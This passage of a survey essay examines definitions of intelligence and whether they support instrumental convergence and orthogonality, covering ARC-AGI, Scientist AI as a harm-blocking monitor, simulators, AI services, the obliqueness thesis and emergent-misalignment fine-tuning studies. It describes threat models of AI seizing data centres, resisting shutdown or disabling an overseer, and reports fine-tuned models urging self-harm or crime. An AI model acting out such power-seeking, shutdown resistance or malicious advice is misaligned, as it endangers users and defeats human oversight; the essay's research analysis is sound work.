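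In the formal version, an "intelligent system" writes a "skill program" to perform a task. During training, the skill program responds to a series of situations, and the system uses feedback from the task to write a better program. The last program must then respond to new situations without further help. A procedure that trains neural networks to play video games is an intelligent system in this sense, while a trained network that plays one game is only a skill program.

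The definition uses four terms. By the "solution" to a task, Chollet means the shortest program that performs well enough at it.

- The scope is the set of tasks on which one compares systems.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in training, counting only what is new to it. If a fast learner has nothing more to learn after ten lessons, the next ninety don't count. A slow learner that needs all hundred has had more experience.
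- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that would remain to be worked out by someone who had the starting system and the shortest program that did perfectly in training.

To see why generalisation can be difficult, suppose a system learns that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but mislabels the next number, −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets this right. Chollet concludes that the simplest rule that worked in the past may be too simple for the future, so preparing for surprises can require a longer program.

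Leaving aside some averaging over different courses of training, each task contributes this much to a system's score:

value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.4 of experience and the second needs 0.9. Ignoring the value and skill terms, which are equal, the first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. A third system whose makers built in the whole solution scores 0, because it had nothing left to work out.

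Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to rank all minds on one absolute scale, and recommends measuring intelligence over tasks that people can learn. He argues that even human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules at finding the longest.

His measure also differs from Legg and Hutter's in a way that matters for instrumental convergence. He usually prefers to measure how efficiently a system reaches a *sufficient* level of skill, so a system gains nothing by perfecting it. He assumes that the system is trying to write good skill programs, but says "we do not attempt to model why". We therefore can't infer from a high score what a system would do with its skills. The ability being measured doesn't give the system a reason to keep itself running,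 but it would make the system a more dangerous part of an agent that had such a reason, because that agent could learn hacking or persuasion from very little practice.

The definition is less useful for recognising danger in a machine that has finished learning. A superb planner that had been frozen so it could never learn anything new would be only a skill program by Chollet's account, but it might still be able to carry out a plan to seize a data centre. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, argues that a system can be intelligent without being able to learn, using the similar case of a language model with fixed parameters that reliably gives correct answers. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet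 wouldn't object much, since he offers his definition as a useful guide for research and not as the only true one.

### Adapting with too little time and knowledge

Chen took the idea of judging definitions of intelligence by Carnap's criteria from the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system working under these limits has limited computing power, has to respond in real time, and may face tasks nobody prepared it for. AIXI, which scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, isn't intelligent by Wang's definition because it has unlimited computing power.

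Wang's definition still involves goals, since a system that adapts must be getting better at something, but those goals can change. Wang's reasoning program, NARS, receives some goals from people and derives others from those goals. Because its resources are limited, it can't keep track of every connection, so a derived goal may outlast the one it came from. Similarly, someone who starts saving to buy a house may keep saving after she has stopped wanting one.

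This makes goal-content integrity less likely, because a system that loses track of its original goals can't do much to protect them. It doesn't make power-seeking less likely, though. If the pi machine worked like NARS, it might first seek processors to compute digits and end up seeking them for their own sake.

### Learning by exploring

Chollet's first benchmark, in 2019, used coloured-grid puzzles. The test-taker saw a few examples of a transformation and had to apply it to a new grid, so they had all the information from the start. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a successor made up of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can take a few kinds of action, but nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. A player scores well by finishing in as few actions as people need.

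In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% in one set-up, and on 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person, as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%.

A test of learning has thus become partly a test of agency. *ARC-AGI-3* tests exploration, because an agent usually has to look for information to get it, and "goal-setting", the ability to work out without instructions which outcomes are worth aiming for. This makes learning harder to separate from instrumental intelligence, since choosing the button that will reveal the most is already a choice of means. It doesn't show that a fast learner must have final goals. The designers of each game decided what counts as winning, and a player who works it out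 has discovered what the task is, much as a new employee does.

### A profile of abilities

Psychologists who measure intelligence have usually started from people's test scores. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others that seemed unrelated, and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, was responsible. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which many modern tests follow, has three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) puts the number of narrow abilities at more than 80.

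Spearman's factor describes how abilities vary together among people. Chollet compares it to physical fitness, which would also show up as a general factor if people took enough athletic tests. Yet even the fittest person couldn't survive on Venus. Abilities may not go together in the same way in machines. For example, a person who could multiply ten-digit numbers instantly would probably be good at other mathematics, but a pocket calculator isn't.

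*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores machines separately on ten equally weighted domains of ability, leaving out smell, touch and bodily movement. A machine that matches a well-educated adult in all ten scores 100%. The paper reports scores for two of OpenAI's models.

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
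| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so the second column describes AI as it was in 2025.

The paper counts planning as one narrow ability within on-the-spot reasoning. It defines planning as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal, but the tester supplies the goal. A machine could score 100% and do nothing between questions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition excludes autonomous agency, and criticizes it for leaving unclear whether a machine that performs well only when prompted would qualify.

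Someone can accept this definition and still worry about instrumental convergence. Omohundro, whose work on "basic AI drives" started the debate, co-wrote the paper. A machine with the full set of abilities would have the instrumental intelligence that Bostrom's argument requires, and would become dangerous if someone also gave it a lasting goal.

A machine's profile of scores across domains is more useful than its total for judging how dangerous it is. Imagine two machines that both score 90%, one because it can't process sound and the other because it can't store new memories. The first could spend years on a plan to acquire resources, while the second would lose track of it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the domain scores because great strength in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Multiplying the scores instead would give GPT-5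 a total of zero, which seems too harsh.

The forgetful machine could also keep written notes. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when the software around it carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved the model's earlier reasoning. A profile of a model on its own may therefore be a poor guide to what it can do with the right software.

### Why a high score can mislead

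Even within one domain, a single score may hide an important weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that solved one would also solve the others.

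The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. Some of this drop is expected, because a model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, whose mistakes are independent, will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). The drop was much bigger for weaker models. Across the 18 models, the gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

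Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so it probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. About three quarters of the wrong answers involved vision, which matters less for a machine that works mainly with text. But a similar gap appears in office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that rank highest on Epoch's own capabilities index.

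Consistency affects the instrumental convergence argument in two opposite ways. If a plan for gaining power had 50 steps, a machine with a 97% chance of getting each one right would complete the plan only 22% of the time, unless it could notice and correct its mistakes. But a machine that refuses to do something dangerous 97% of the time will eventually do it if it has enough opportunities.

### Explaining the world without acting on it

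*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that restates the convergence argument, also proposes an alternative to agents called "Scientist AI". The team behind it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, thinks a system needs intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals to be a dangerous agent. They would build a system with a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

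Scientist AI would have two parts. One would come up with theories to explain what people have observed and estimate how probable each theory is. The other would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose patients who take a certain drug recover quickly. The system might give a 60% probability to the theory that the drug works and 40% to the theory that healthier patients happened to take it. If a new patient who takes the drug has a 90% chance of recovering quickly on the first theory and a 30% chance on the second, the answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. The system would report this figure, and a doctor would decide whether to prescribe the drug.

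Intelligence here means understanding, which would be measured by the accuracy of the system's probabilities. Chen objects that prediction alone doesn't explain how the predictor benefits, but this wouldn't trouble Bengio and colleagues, who want people to benefit. A system with no stake in what happens after it answers has no reason to protect itself or gather resources. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and other software would block the action if the probability was too high.

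The most interesting objection is that making good predictions may itself require choosing means. No system has time to do every relevant calculation, so it must decide which ones are worth doing. Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence* about software that only searches for solutions to problems. If the software is clever enough to plan its search, its plan might include getting more computing power. Learning can also require choosing experiments. A scientist who only read existing data would learn less than one who could also run experiments, and nobody could pass the ARC-AGI-3 test just by watching.

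For calculations, a good reply is that engineers can limit the system to choosing among calculations on hardware it already has, as a chess program does when it decides which moves to examine more deeply. Such a program chooses means, but renting more computers isn't one of its options. This works only if the limits hold, so it depends partly on ordinary computer security. Bengio and colleagues add that a question has only one correct probability given the evidence and the system's starting assumptions. More computing power should therefore bring the system's answers closer to that probability, rather than leave it free to develop preferences about the world.

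People can stay in charge of experiments. The system could estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and researchers could decide which ones to run. Its estimates would still be answers to questions. But this is slower than letting a machine run its own laboratory, and it gets harder to supervise as research programmes get longer. If the system recommends a dull experiment now because it will make a better one possible in three years, the researchers may be carrying out a plan they don't fully understand.

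Predictions can also change what they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause a run on the bank, and a system that learned to make its forecasts come true would be affecting the world after all. Stuart Armstrong has suggested occasionally keeping an answer unread and training the system only on those answers. An unread forecast can't cause a bank run, so training would never reward the system for causing one.

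### Putting a predictor inside an agent

Someone could still use a predictor to build an agent. A short program could list some possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, carry out the one with the highest probability, and repeat. If the goal is to compute more digits of pi and the predictor is accurate, the result is Bostrom's pi machine.

Ng defines intelligence without mentioning goals, as the ability to produce new examples of a concept after seeing some. If the concept is "ways of transporting people", a system that has seen a horse might produce a car. Its examples are good enough if a chosen set of judges can't tell them apart from real ones, within some margin of error. The definition is very broad, and Ng accepts that a species shows intelligence when it reproduces. Little has to change to bring in goals, because one possible concept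 is "behaviour that earns the most reward in this environment". Ng points out that a system that produces good examples of this concept is intelligent in something like Legg and Hutter's sense. Similarly, if someone asked such a system for examples of successful ways to take over a company, it would produce plans for doing so.

Defenders of Scientist AI can agree with all this. If turning a predictor into an agent takes an extra program, then intelligence and goal-directedness are separate, and people can choose whether to combine them. The predictor could also help defend against agents that other people build. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence *by itself* leads to power-seeking, but it is less reassuring about the future, because one careless or malicious user would be enough to combine them.

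### Simulators of many characters

Large language models are initially trained to predict how human-written text continues. *Simulators* (2022), an online essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that people misunderstand such a model when they ask what it wants, because the model is a simulator and the characters in its text are what it simulates. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which determine what every person does without sharing anyone's aims.

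In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe a game in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person playing this game would have an object in mind from the start. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. It seems the chatbot never chose an object and was only continuing a conversation in which someone had chosen one.

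On this view, intelligence is the ability to continue many kinds of text convincingly. A model that can write both a saint and a poisoner has no reason of its own to seek power, but its characters may have plenty. If a conversation reads like a story about a computer that is about to be switched off, the model is likely to continue it with the computer trying to prevent this. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a chatbot playing such a character could do real harm if it can send emails or spend money, even if its survival instinct is only part of the role.

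A good simulator also needs instrumental intelligence. To continue the record of a chess game between grandmasters, a model has to work out what a grandmaster would play, which means finding good moves. The model uses this skill to pursue the goals of whichever character it is simulating, so a prompt may be enough to redirect it.

The view best fits a model that has had only its initial training. Developers then train the model to play one character, a helpful assistant, and reward it for completing tasks. Janus can reply that the assistant is still a character, and that an unusual prompt can sometimes make the model drop it. That may be right. But if the model plays this character in nearly every conversation, and training has favoured versions of it that get results, the character's goals are what matter for predicting the system's behaviour.

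### Services instead of agents

The engineer K. Eric Drexler doubts that highly capable AI needs to have a character. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that writers on superintelligence confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even if she can't do much yet, and we call an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. In machines, learning and competence can be completely separate, since one system can train another and then play no part in how people use it.

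Drexler therefore expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, which he called comprehensive AI services. Each would do a particular kind of task, and some would develop new services. The whole collection could eventually do anything that a superintelligent agent could. If a city wanted a bridge, for example, one service could forecast the traffic, several others could propose designs, and another could look for faults in them. The city council would then choose a design. On this account, general intelligence is a property of the whole collection, measured by the range of tasks that the collection can do or quickly learn to do.

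A service of this kind has less use for power than the pi machine does. The design service has a deadline and fixed computing time, and its task ends when it delivers a design. More computers might help it design a better bridge, but it can't acquire them as part of its task. Even improving AI doesn't require an agent that tries to improve itself, because the services that develop AI work on other systems. Drexler thought people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI without agents that have broad, long-term goals, though he didn't claim that such agents were impossible or safe.

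AI has turned out to be less specialised than this picture suggests. Companies now sell general-purpose models that can translate, write programs and give legal advice. Drexler's idea can still hold, since a general model can work on one limited request at a time. A harder problem is that services can form an agent together even if none of them is an agent alone. A company could connect a forecasting service to a planning service and a purchasing service, instruct them to increase profits every year, and leave them running. The combination would have a lasting goal and the means to acquire resources, although each part only did what another part requested.

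Drexler's answer is to keep people and competing services at the points where the parts connect. The council can compare designs from several independent sources, and a service that checks designs gains nothing by approving a bad one. These precautions seem workable for a bridge, which the council can take years to consider. They would be much harder to maintain in a business that makes thousands of decisions an hour, where waiting for a person to approve each one would remove most of the advantage of using AI.

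## Whether intelligence and values can vary independently

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that if someone connects capable services into an agent with a lasting goal, the agent's intelligence hardly limits what that goal could be. But people use the thesis to make three claims of very different strength, and an argument for one may not support the others.

| Reading | Claim | What would count against it |
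|---|---|---|
| Possibility | For almost any final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist. | A proof that some ordinary goal is incompatible with high intelligence |
| Buildability | If people can build highly intelligent agents at all, they can build them with almost any final goal. | Well-funded attempts to build capable systems with certain goals keep failing, while attempts with other goals succeed |
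| Independence | Among the systems people actually build, a system's intelligence tells us nothing about its goals. | A reliable correlation between capability and particular goals |

Bostrom defends the possibility reading and tries to make it compatible with rival views of motivation. Even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs are enough on their own to move people to act, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them, or it might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire.

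Bostrom's wording also encourages the independence reading, because he pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes, and "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated" in statistics. But even if the two were independent, it wouldn't follow that advanced AI is likely to be hostile. Some people argue that a superintelligence will almost certainly lack goals compatible with human life because those are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, but this wrongly assumes that building an AI is like drawing a goal at random. Most developers want to build machines that people can live with, and how often they succeed is an empirical question that we can't settle by reasoning about which minds are possible.

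### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong gives the most detailed defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He begins by admitting that "taken literally" it is false. Like Bostrom, he makes exceptions for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and for goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. He defends the thesis for all other goals.

To argue that intelligence can be combined with different goals, Armstrong starts with AIXI, an idealized agent that would pursue whatever earned it reward. AIXI can't exist, so he imagines something like it designing the best real-world agent for the same goal. That agent would be both intelligent and committed to the goal. Anyone who denies that such an agent could exist has to say that a highly motivated society with vast resources would fail to design one even in a million years. This seems a strong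 argument, as long as intelligence means what Armstrong takes it to mean. He would rather call it "efficiency", and he points out that the choice of word affects how plausible a claim sounds. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms would carry out the same task.

Armstrong makes a weaker claim about buildability, saying that his arguments make it more likely but don't prove it. One argument is that humans have had a wide range of motives, including those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, so if people can build a human-level AI, they can probably build one with any motive that some human has had. In another, he imagines an AI with two parts. The first checks whether the AI is making progress towards some measurable goal, and punishes or erases the second if it isn't. The second wants only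 to survive, so it works hard on the goal. But if the second part were intelligent enough, it would look for a way to disable the first, so this design becomes less reliable as the second part gets more intelligent.

His argument from oracles, superintelligent systems that only answer questions, is better. Connecting an oracle to a human-level AI with almost any goal would produce something that acts like a superintelligence with that goal, just as a short program could turn a predictor into the pi machine. A critic of buildability therefore has to deny that oracles are possible or explain why the combination would fail. Müller and Cannon might say that the human-level part would reconsider its goal after learning enough from the oracle, but they would need to show that this nearly always happens.

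Armstrong also considers the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a few goals. Designers who knew of such a tendency would try to prevent it, since it would defeat their aims. They might fail, but accidents and faulty programming could make machines' goals diverge as easily as converge.

None of this supports the claim that intelligence and values are independent. Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the goals an agent *could* have, but this doesn't tell us which goals it is likely to have. Intelligence could still make some goals more likely, just as living in Reykjavik makes someone much more likely to speak Icelandic, even though almost anyone could learn it. For designers, Armstrong concludes only that they can't rely on intelligence to make a machine's goals good.

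### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that agents divide neatly into intelligence and goals. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she rejects two extreme views. The "diagonal" view is that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality is that an intelligent agent can have any given goal with no complication beyond the difficulty of computing how to pursue it. Taylor thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without giving every agent the same ones.

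Taylor takes the strong form to imply something about the length of the program needed to specify an agent:

length of agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

This is wrong if a goal can reuse concepts that the intelligence already contains. Suppose that two goals each take 100 bits to describe from scratch, but one can reuse existing concepts and so adds only 80 bits to the agent's description. If each extra bit halves an agent's probability, as it halves an environment's weight in Legg and Hutter's measure, the agent with that goal is 2²⁰, or about a million, times more likely than the other. The example shows how some combinations of intelligence and goals could be far more natural than others even if all are possible. The figure isn't a forecast, because nobody builds AI by drawing programs at random.

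An agent's concepts also change as it learns. Someone who wants to keep every room in a house tidy may discover that the house has more rooms than she thought, connected in different ways, and then has to decide what her goal covers. A paperclip maximiser that revised its physics would likewise have to decide what counts as a paperclip. Taylor doubts that anyone has found a satisfactory general method for translating old goals into new concepts. The pi machine would have less trouble because the digits of pi don't depend on physics, but the machine might still have to decide what counts as calculating a digit.

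Taylor also argues that an agent's choices alone don't reveal which beliefs and values produced them. For example, Ann and Ben could make the same choices even though Ann thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely, while Ben thinks rain is twice as likely as sunshine but cares half as much as Ann does about what happens when it rains.

| | Chance of rain | Value of umbrella (rain, sun) | Value of no umbrella (rain, sun) | Expected value of umbrella | Expected value of no umbrella |
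|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | 6, 4 | 0, 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 2/3 | 3, 4 | 0, 8 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

Ben's expected values are always two thirds of Ann's, so the two will make the same choices. Beliefs change as an agent becomes more intelligent, and Taylor thinks that if beliefs can be redescribed as values, values are unlikely to stay fixed while beliefs change. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, because someone could reply that a fixed part of an agent's beliefs belongs with its values and only the rest changes with further thought.

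One reader of the essay defended orthogonality by asking why a goal has to be within an agent's powers, given that people often want things they can't achieve. Taylor answered that she meant the ability to have the goal at all. Animals that can't do mathematics, for example, don't value mathematical beauty. That is true, but Bostrom already allows that simple minds may be unable to hold complicated goals. To predict what a superintelligence would want, we need to know which goals a *highly* intelligent agent can't hold, and Taylor's arguments don't rule out many. She thinks something like a paperclip maximiser is probably possible. She mainly disputes the assumption that a forecaster can treat intelligence and values as unrelated.

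Estimates of how closely intelligence and values are related are still guesses. Taylor put the angle between them at about 3 degrees, meaning that goals almost converge, and a reader suggested 60. Taylor admitted that it was unclear what the angle measured. She also thinks it is probably impossible to align a superintelligence with the values people have now, because those values wouldn't survive the change in concepts. She thinks people can still influence the future, as one can steer a boat in a strong current.

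### Selection pressure

Taylor discusses the diagonal view because of the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks values drift towards intelligence itself. Writers who follow Land argue that a narrow goal is a disadvantage, because each time a paperclip maximiser improves its understanding of the world, it has to work out again what its goal refers to. A rival that values becoming more capable avoids this work and should eventually win. They add that means can turn into ends, as they have in people. Curiosity may have helped our ancestors explore the next valley, but it now leads people to map the oldest light in the universe.

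The obvious reply is that a paperclip maximiser can value capability as a means and pursue it just as hard. The argument then depends on how much the narrow goal slows growth. If one system grows by 10% a year and its rival by 9.9%, because the rival spends some effort tracking paperclips, the first will be less than 10% larger after a century. A much bigger difference in growth rates would separate them quickly, but nobody has shown that the difference is big. Selection also needs competitors, and a paperclip maximiser that had already defeated them all could survive despite some inefficiency. Land's followers answer that it would still have to police its own copies and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. It would need intelligence for those tasks, but only as a means.

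If this account is right, instrumental convergence becomes stronger. Bostrom's pi machine seeks resources to compute more digits of pi, and would stop if more resources no longer helped. A machine that had come to value its own capability as an end in itself would not have that reason to stop, and this account gives no reason to think it would care about people.

### Values as a filter

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also denies that intelligence and values are separate, but draws a much more comforting conclusion. He traces values to the need of living things to keep themselves alive. Natural selection eliminates animals that eat poisonous berries, but an animal that spits out anything bitter avoids being poisoned. Heylighen calls such a mechanism a "vicarious selector" because it stands in for natural selection. People have evolved many of these selectors, which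 respond to different situations and often conflict.

Heylighen thinks intelligence depends on these selectors because they pick out what is worth thinking about. A chess player with 30 options on each of 60 turns would face 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than any computer could examine. He says language models get their filter from human writing. If asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, a model will give a plausible plan for a factory. Heylighen puts the probability that it would suggest feeding people into the factory at zero, because the idea is so alien to what people write. He also rejects instrumental convergence because no machine could list every possible obstacle to making paperclips, from rust to nesting birds, let alone plan how to remove them all.

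Chess fits his argument poorly, because AlphaZero doesn't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either. It learned which moves deserve attention, and what it learned serves the single goal of winning. Intelligent systems need some way to tell what is relevant, but it doesn't have to include human ethics. A machine can also seek power without removing every obstacle, since it can start with the few it notices.

Heylighen makes one large exception to his reassurance. If people let AI agents copy themselves with variations, selection would favour the agents that spread best, and these might compete with people for electricity. He and Land's followers therefore expect similar behaviour from machines that compete to survive. But Heylighen expects people to keep selecting AI systems for their usefulness, while Land's followers expect competition among the machines to replace that selection.

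### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on language models show how far skills and values can vary independently in systems that people build. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a narrow task. They used 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity.

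Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code and on insecure code framed as educational. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither produced the effect. The result for educational insecure code may not generalize, since *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a later study in which training other models on such code did increase misalignment.

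Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind. They tested the copies on 44 other prompts. Copies trained on wrong answers in any of the subjects became broadly misaligned, but those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

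Later studies report very different rates of the effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8% of the time after training on medicine, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a rate above 40% for OLMo 3 7B, a small open model that gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a replication that found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, and another study with rates well under 1%. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the training data mixed bad advice with ordinary conversations. Five of the six models showed almost no effect, and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

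Some of this variation comes from the form of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also measured, inside the model before fine-tuning, how close each prompt was to the training data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers (the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73).

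The two teams explain the spread differently. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is strongest when the model reads the words of morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that training on bad answers strengthens a "toxic persona" the model had already learned from human writing. Li and colleagues reject this account, partly because prompting a model to act evil doesn't produce the same relation to distance. On either explanation, training a model on a narrow set of answers also changes behavior that nobody was trying to train.

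That is evidence against the idea that developers can train one behaviour and leave the rest of a model's values alone. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples. Still, the success of mixing in ordinary conversations suggests that developers can limit how far the behaviour spreads.

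A defender of orthogonality can accept all of this and point to the control models, which also learned a task but stayed aligned because their training answers were correct. Domingues and colleagues found the same in a larger comparison of eight models and thirteen training datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers, and those copies showed almost no misalignment. The models' conduct therefore changed because of the content of the answers, not simply because the models learned a task.

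The experiments even lend some support to the possibility and buildability readings. Copies of one model, with much the same abilities, can behave very differently after training on a few thousand examples. Wang and colleagues cite a small model (14 billion parameters) that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers were coherent. Coherence is only part of capability, which is why Domingues and colleagues test capability separately. The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which left 0.1% of its answers misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that such quick recoveries can be misleading. In its experiments, the speed came largely from differences in the length of the training answers, although models could still switch back and forth between good and bad conduct after the researchers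 corrected for length.

These results weaken Heylighen's argument. Human writing contains many villains as well as people who condemn them, and a little further training can make a model sound like the villains. Training a model on human writing therefore doesn't guarantee that its filter will stay humane.

These studies are less informative about independence, because few of them compare models of different intelligence. In the replication with 12 open models, the effect appeared mostly in the largest ones, while the study with rates under 1% found no reliable trend with size. A better test would give the same training to a series of increasingly capable models and check whether their values drifted in the same direction. It would also have to measure more than one kind of bad conduct, since Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can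 differ greatly in what they do wrong.

A defender could also object that a malicious answer isn't a final goal. A model that recommends robbing a bank in one conversation may pursue no goals between conversations, and the orthogonality thesis is about agents that pursue goals.

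## Whether more capable systems become goal-directed

Under several definitions of intelligence, a machine could be highly intelligent and have no ends of its own. A defender of the instrumental convergence argument could reply that, however we define intelligence, highly capable machines will end up choosing means to ends. Defenders have based this claim on the logic of consistent choice, the way developers train AI, and what customers will pay for.

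### What having a goal could mean

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that having a goal is largely a matter of behaving in ways that can be predicted by assuming the goal. One could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, or from its program. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, work out the best move and expect it to play that. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, and held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and desires.

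Others say that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents an outcome and guides its actions towards that outcome. Herbert, the robot that collected drink cans, had a goal by Dennett's standard but not by this stricter one. The difference matters for forecasting because a system that represents the outcome can look for new means when the old ones fail, while Herbert could only go on closing its hand.

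A common worry about Dennett's view is that it makes a system's goals depend on the observer's interpretation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points to formal measures of goal-directedness as an answer, since they make that interpretation explicit and quantify it. For example, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

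Suppose a robot faces four doors each day, and its charger is behind a different one each time. A random guess at the robot's choice is right a quarter of the time. If the robot always picks the charger's door, assuming that it wants the charger improves prediction by 2 bits per choice (log₂ 4). If it picks that door 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the improvement is about 0.64 bits. If it always takes the leftmost door, the improvement is 0 bits when we assume it wants the charger and 2 bits when we assume it wants the leftmost door. The improvement therefore depends on which goal someone has proposed, and it can't distinguish between two goals that predict the same behaviour.

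*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses a less demanding definition, under which a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts medical scans and learns only to match the evidence has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers make it count one kind of mistake twice as heavily as the other. A language model that has only learned to predict human text isn't goal-directed either, but it usually becomes so when developers train it to follow instructions and reward it for answers that people like.

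Goal-directedness of this kind is common and mostly harmless. The scan sorter has a preference but can't plan. Instrumental convergence applies only to systems that plan and whose goals last long enough for survival or extra resources to help achieve them.

### Money pumps

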